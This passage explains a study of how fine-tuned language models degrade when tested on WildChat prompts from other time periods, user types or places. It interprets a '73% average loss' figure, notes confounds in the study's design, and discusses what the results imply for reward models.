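| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Models tuned on older prompts did only slightly worse than the models they were compared with, though they fell further behind as the time gap grew. Models tuned on data from one type of user or one place lost almost every comparison when tested on another. The paper's abstract reports large performance drops and a "73% average loss". That figure is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy, and a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

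The size of the shift in prompts predicted the drop in performance poorly. Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet the models lost about twice as many comparisons across user types. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between periods, but the models lost about 77% of comparisons, compared with 44% across periods. A test that detects a shift in inputs would therefore be a poor measure of how much worse a model had become.

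Part of this contrast comes from the design of the study. The researchers tuned the rival for the eighth period, for example, on a random sample from all eight periods, so only about an eighth of its data came from that period. They tuned the rivals for types of user and places only on data from the test population, which gave those rivals a larger advantage. Heavy users also sent many prompts built on the same template, so a rival could have learned from near copies of the test prompts even though the researchers kept the training and test prompts separate.

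A change of model may also have influenced the results, because the responses in WildChat came from several OpenAI models over more than a year. If later users received responses from better models, the rivals learned from better examples as well as newer prompts. A researcher could separate the two effects by having one fixed model answer all the prompts again before tuning.

The study tested models that write responses, so its figures don't apply to reward models. A reward model in use would receive the same changes in prompts, but the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues suggests that new prompts alone may reduce its accuracy less than new responses do. To measure the effect of new users on a reward model, a developer would have to collect preference pairs from those users.
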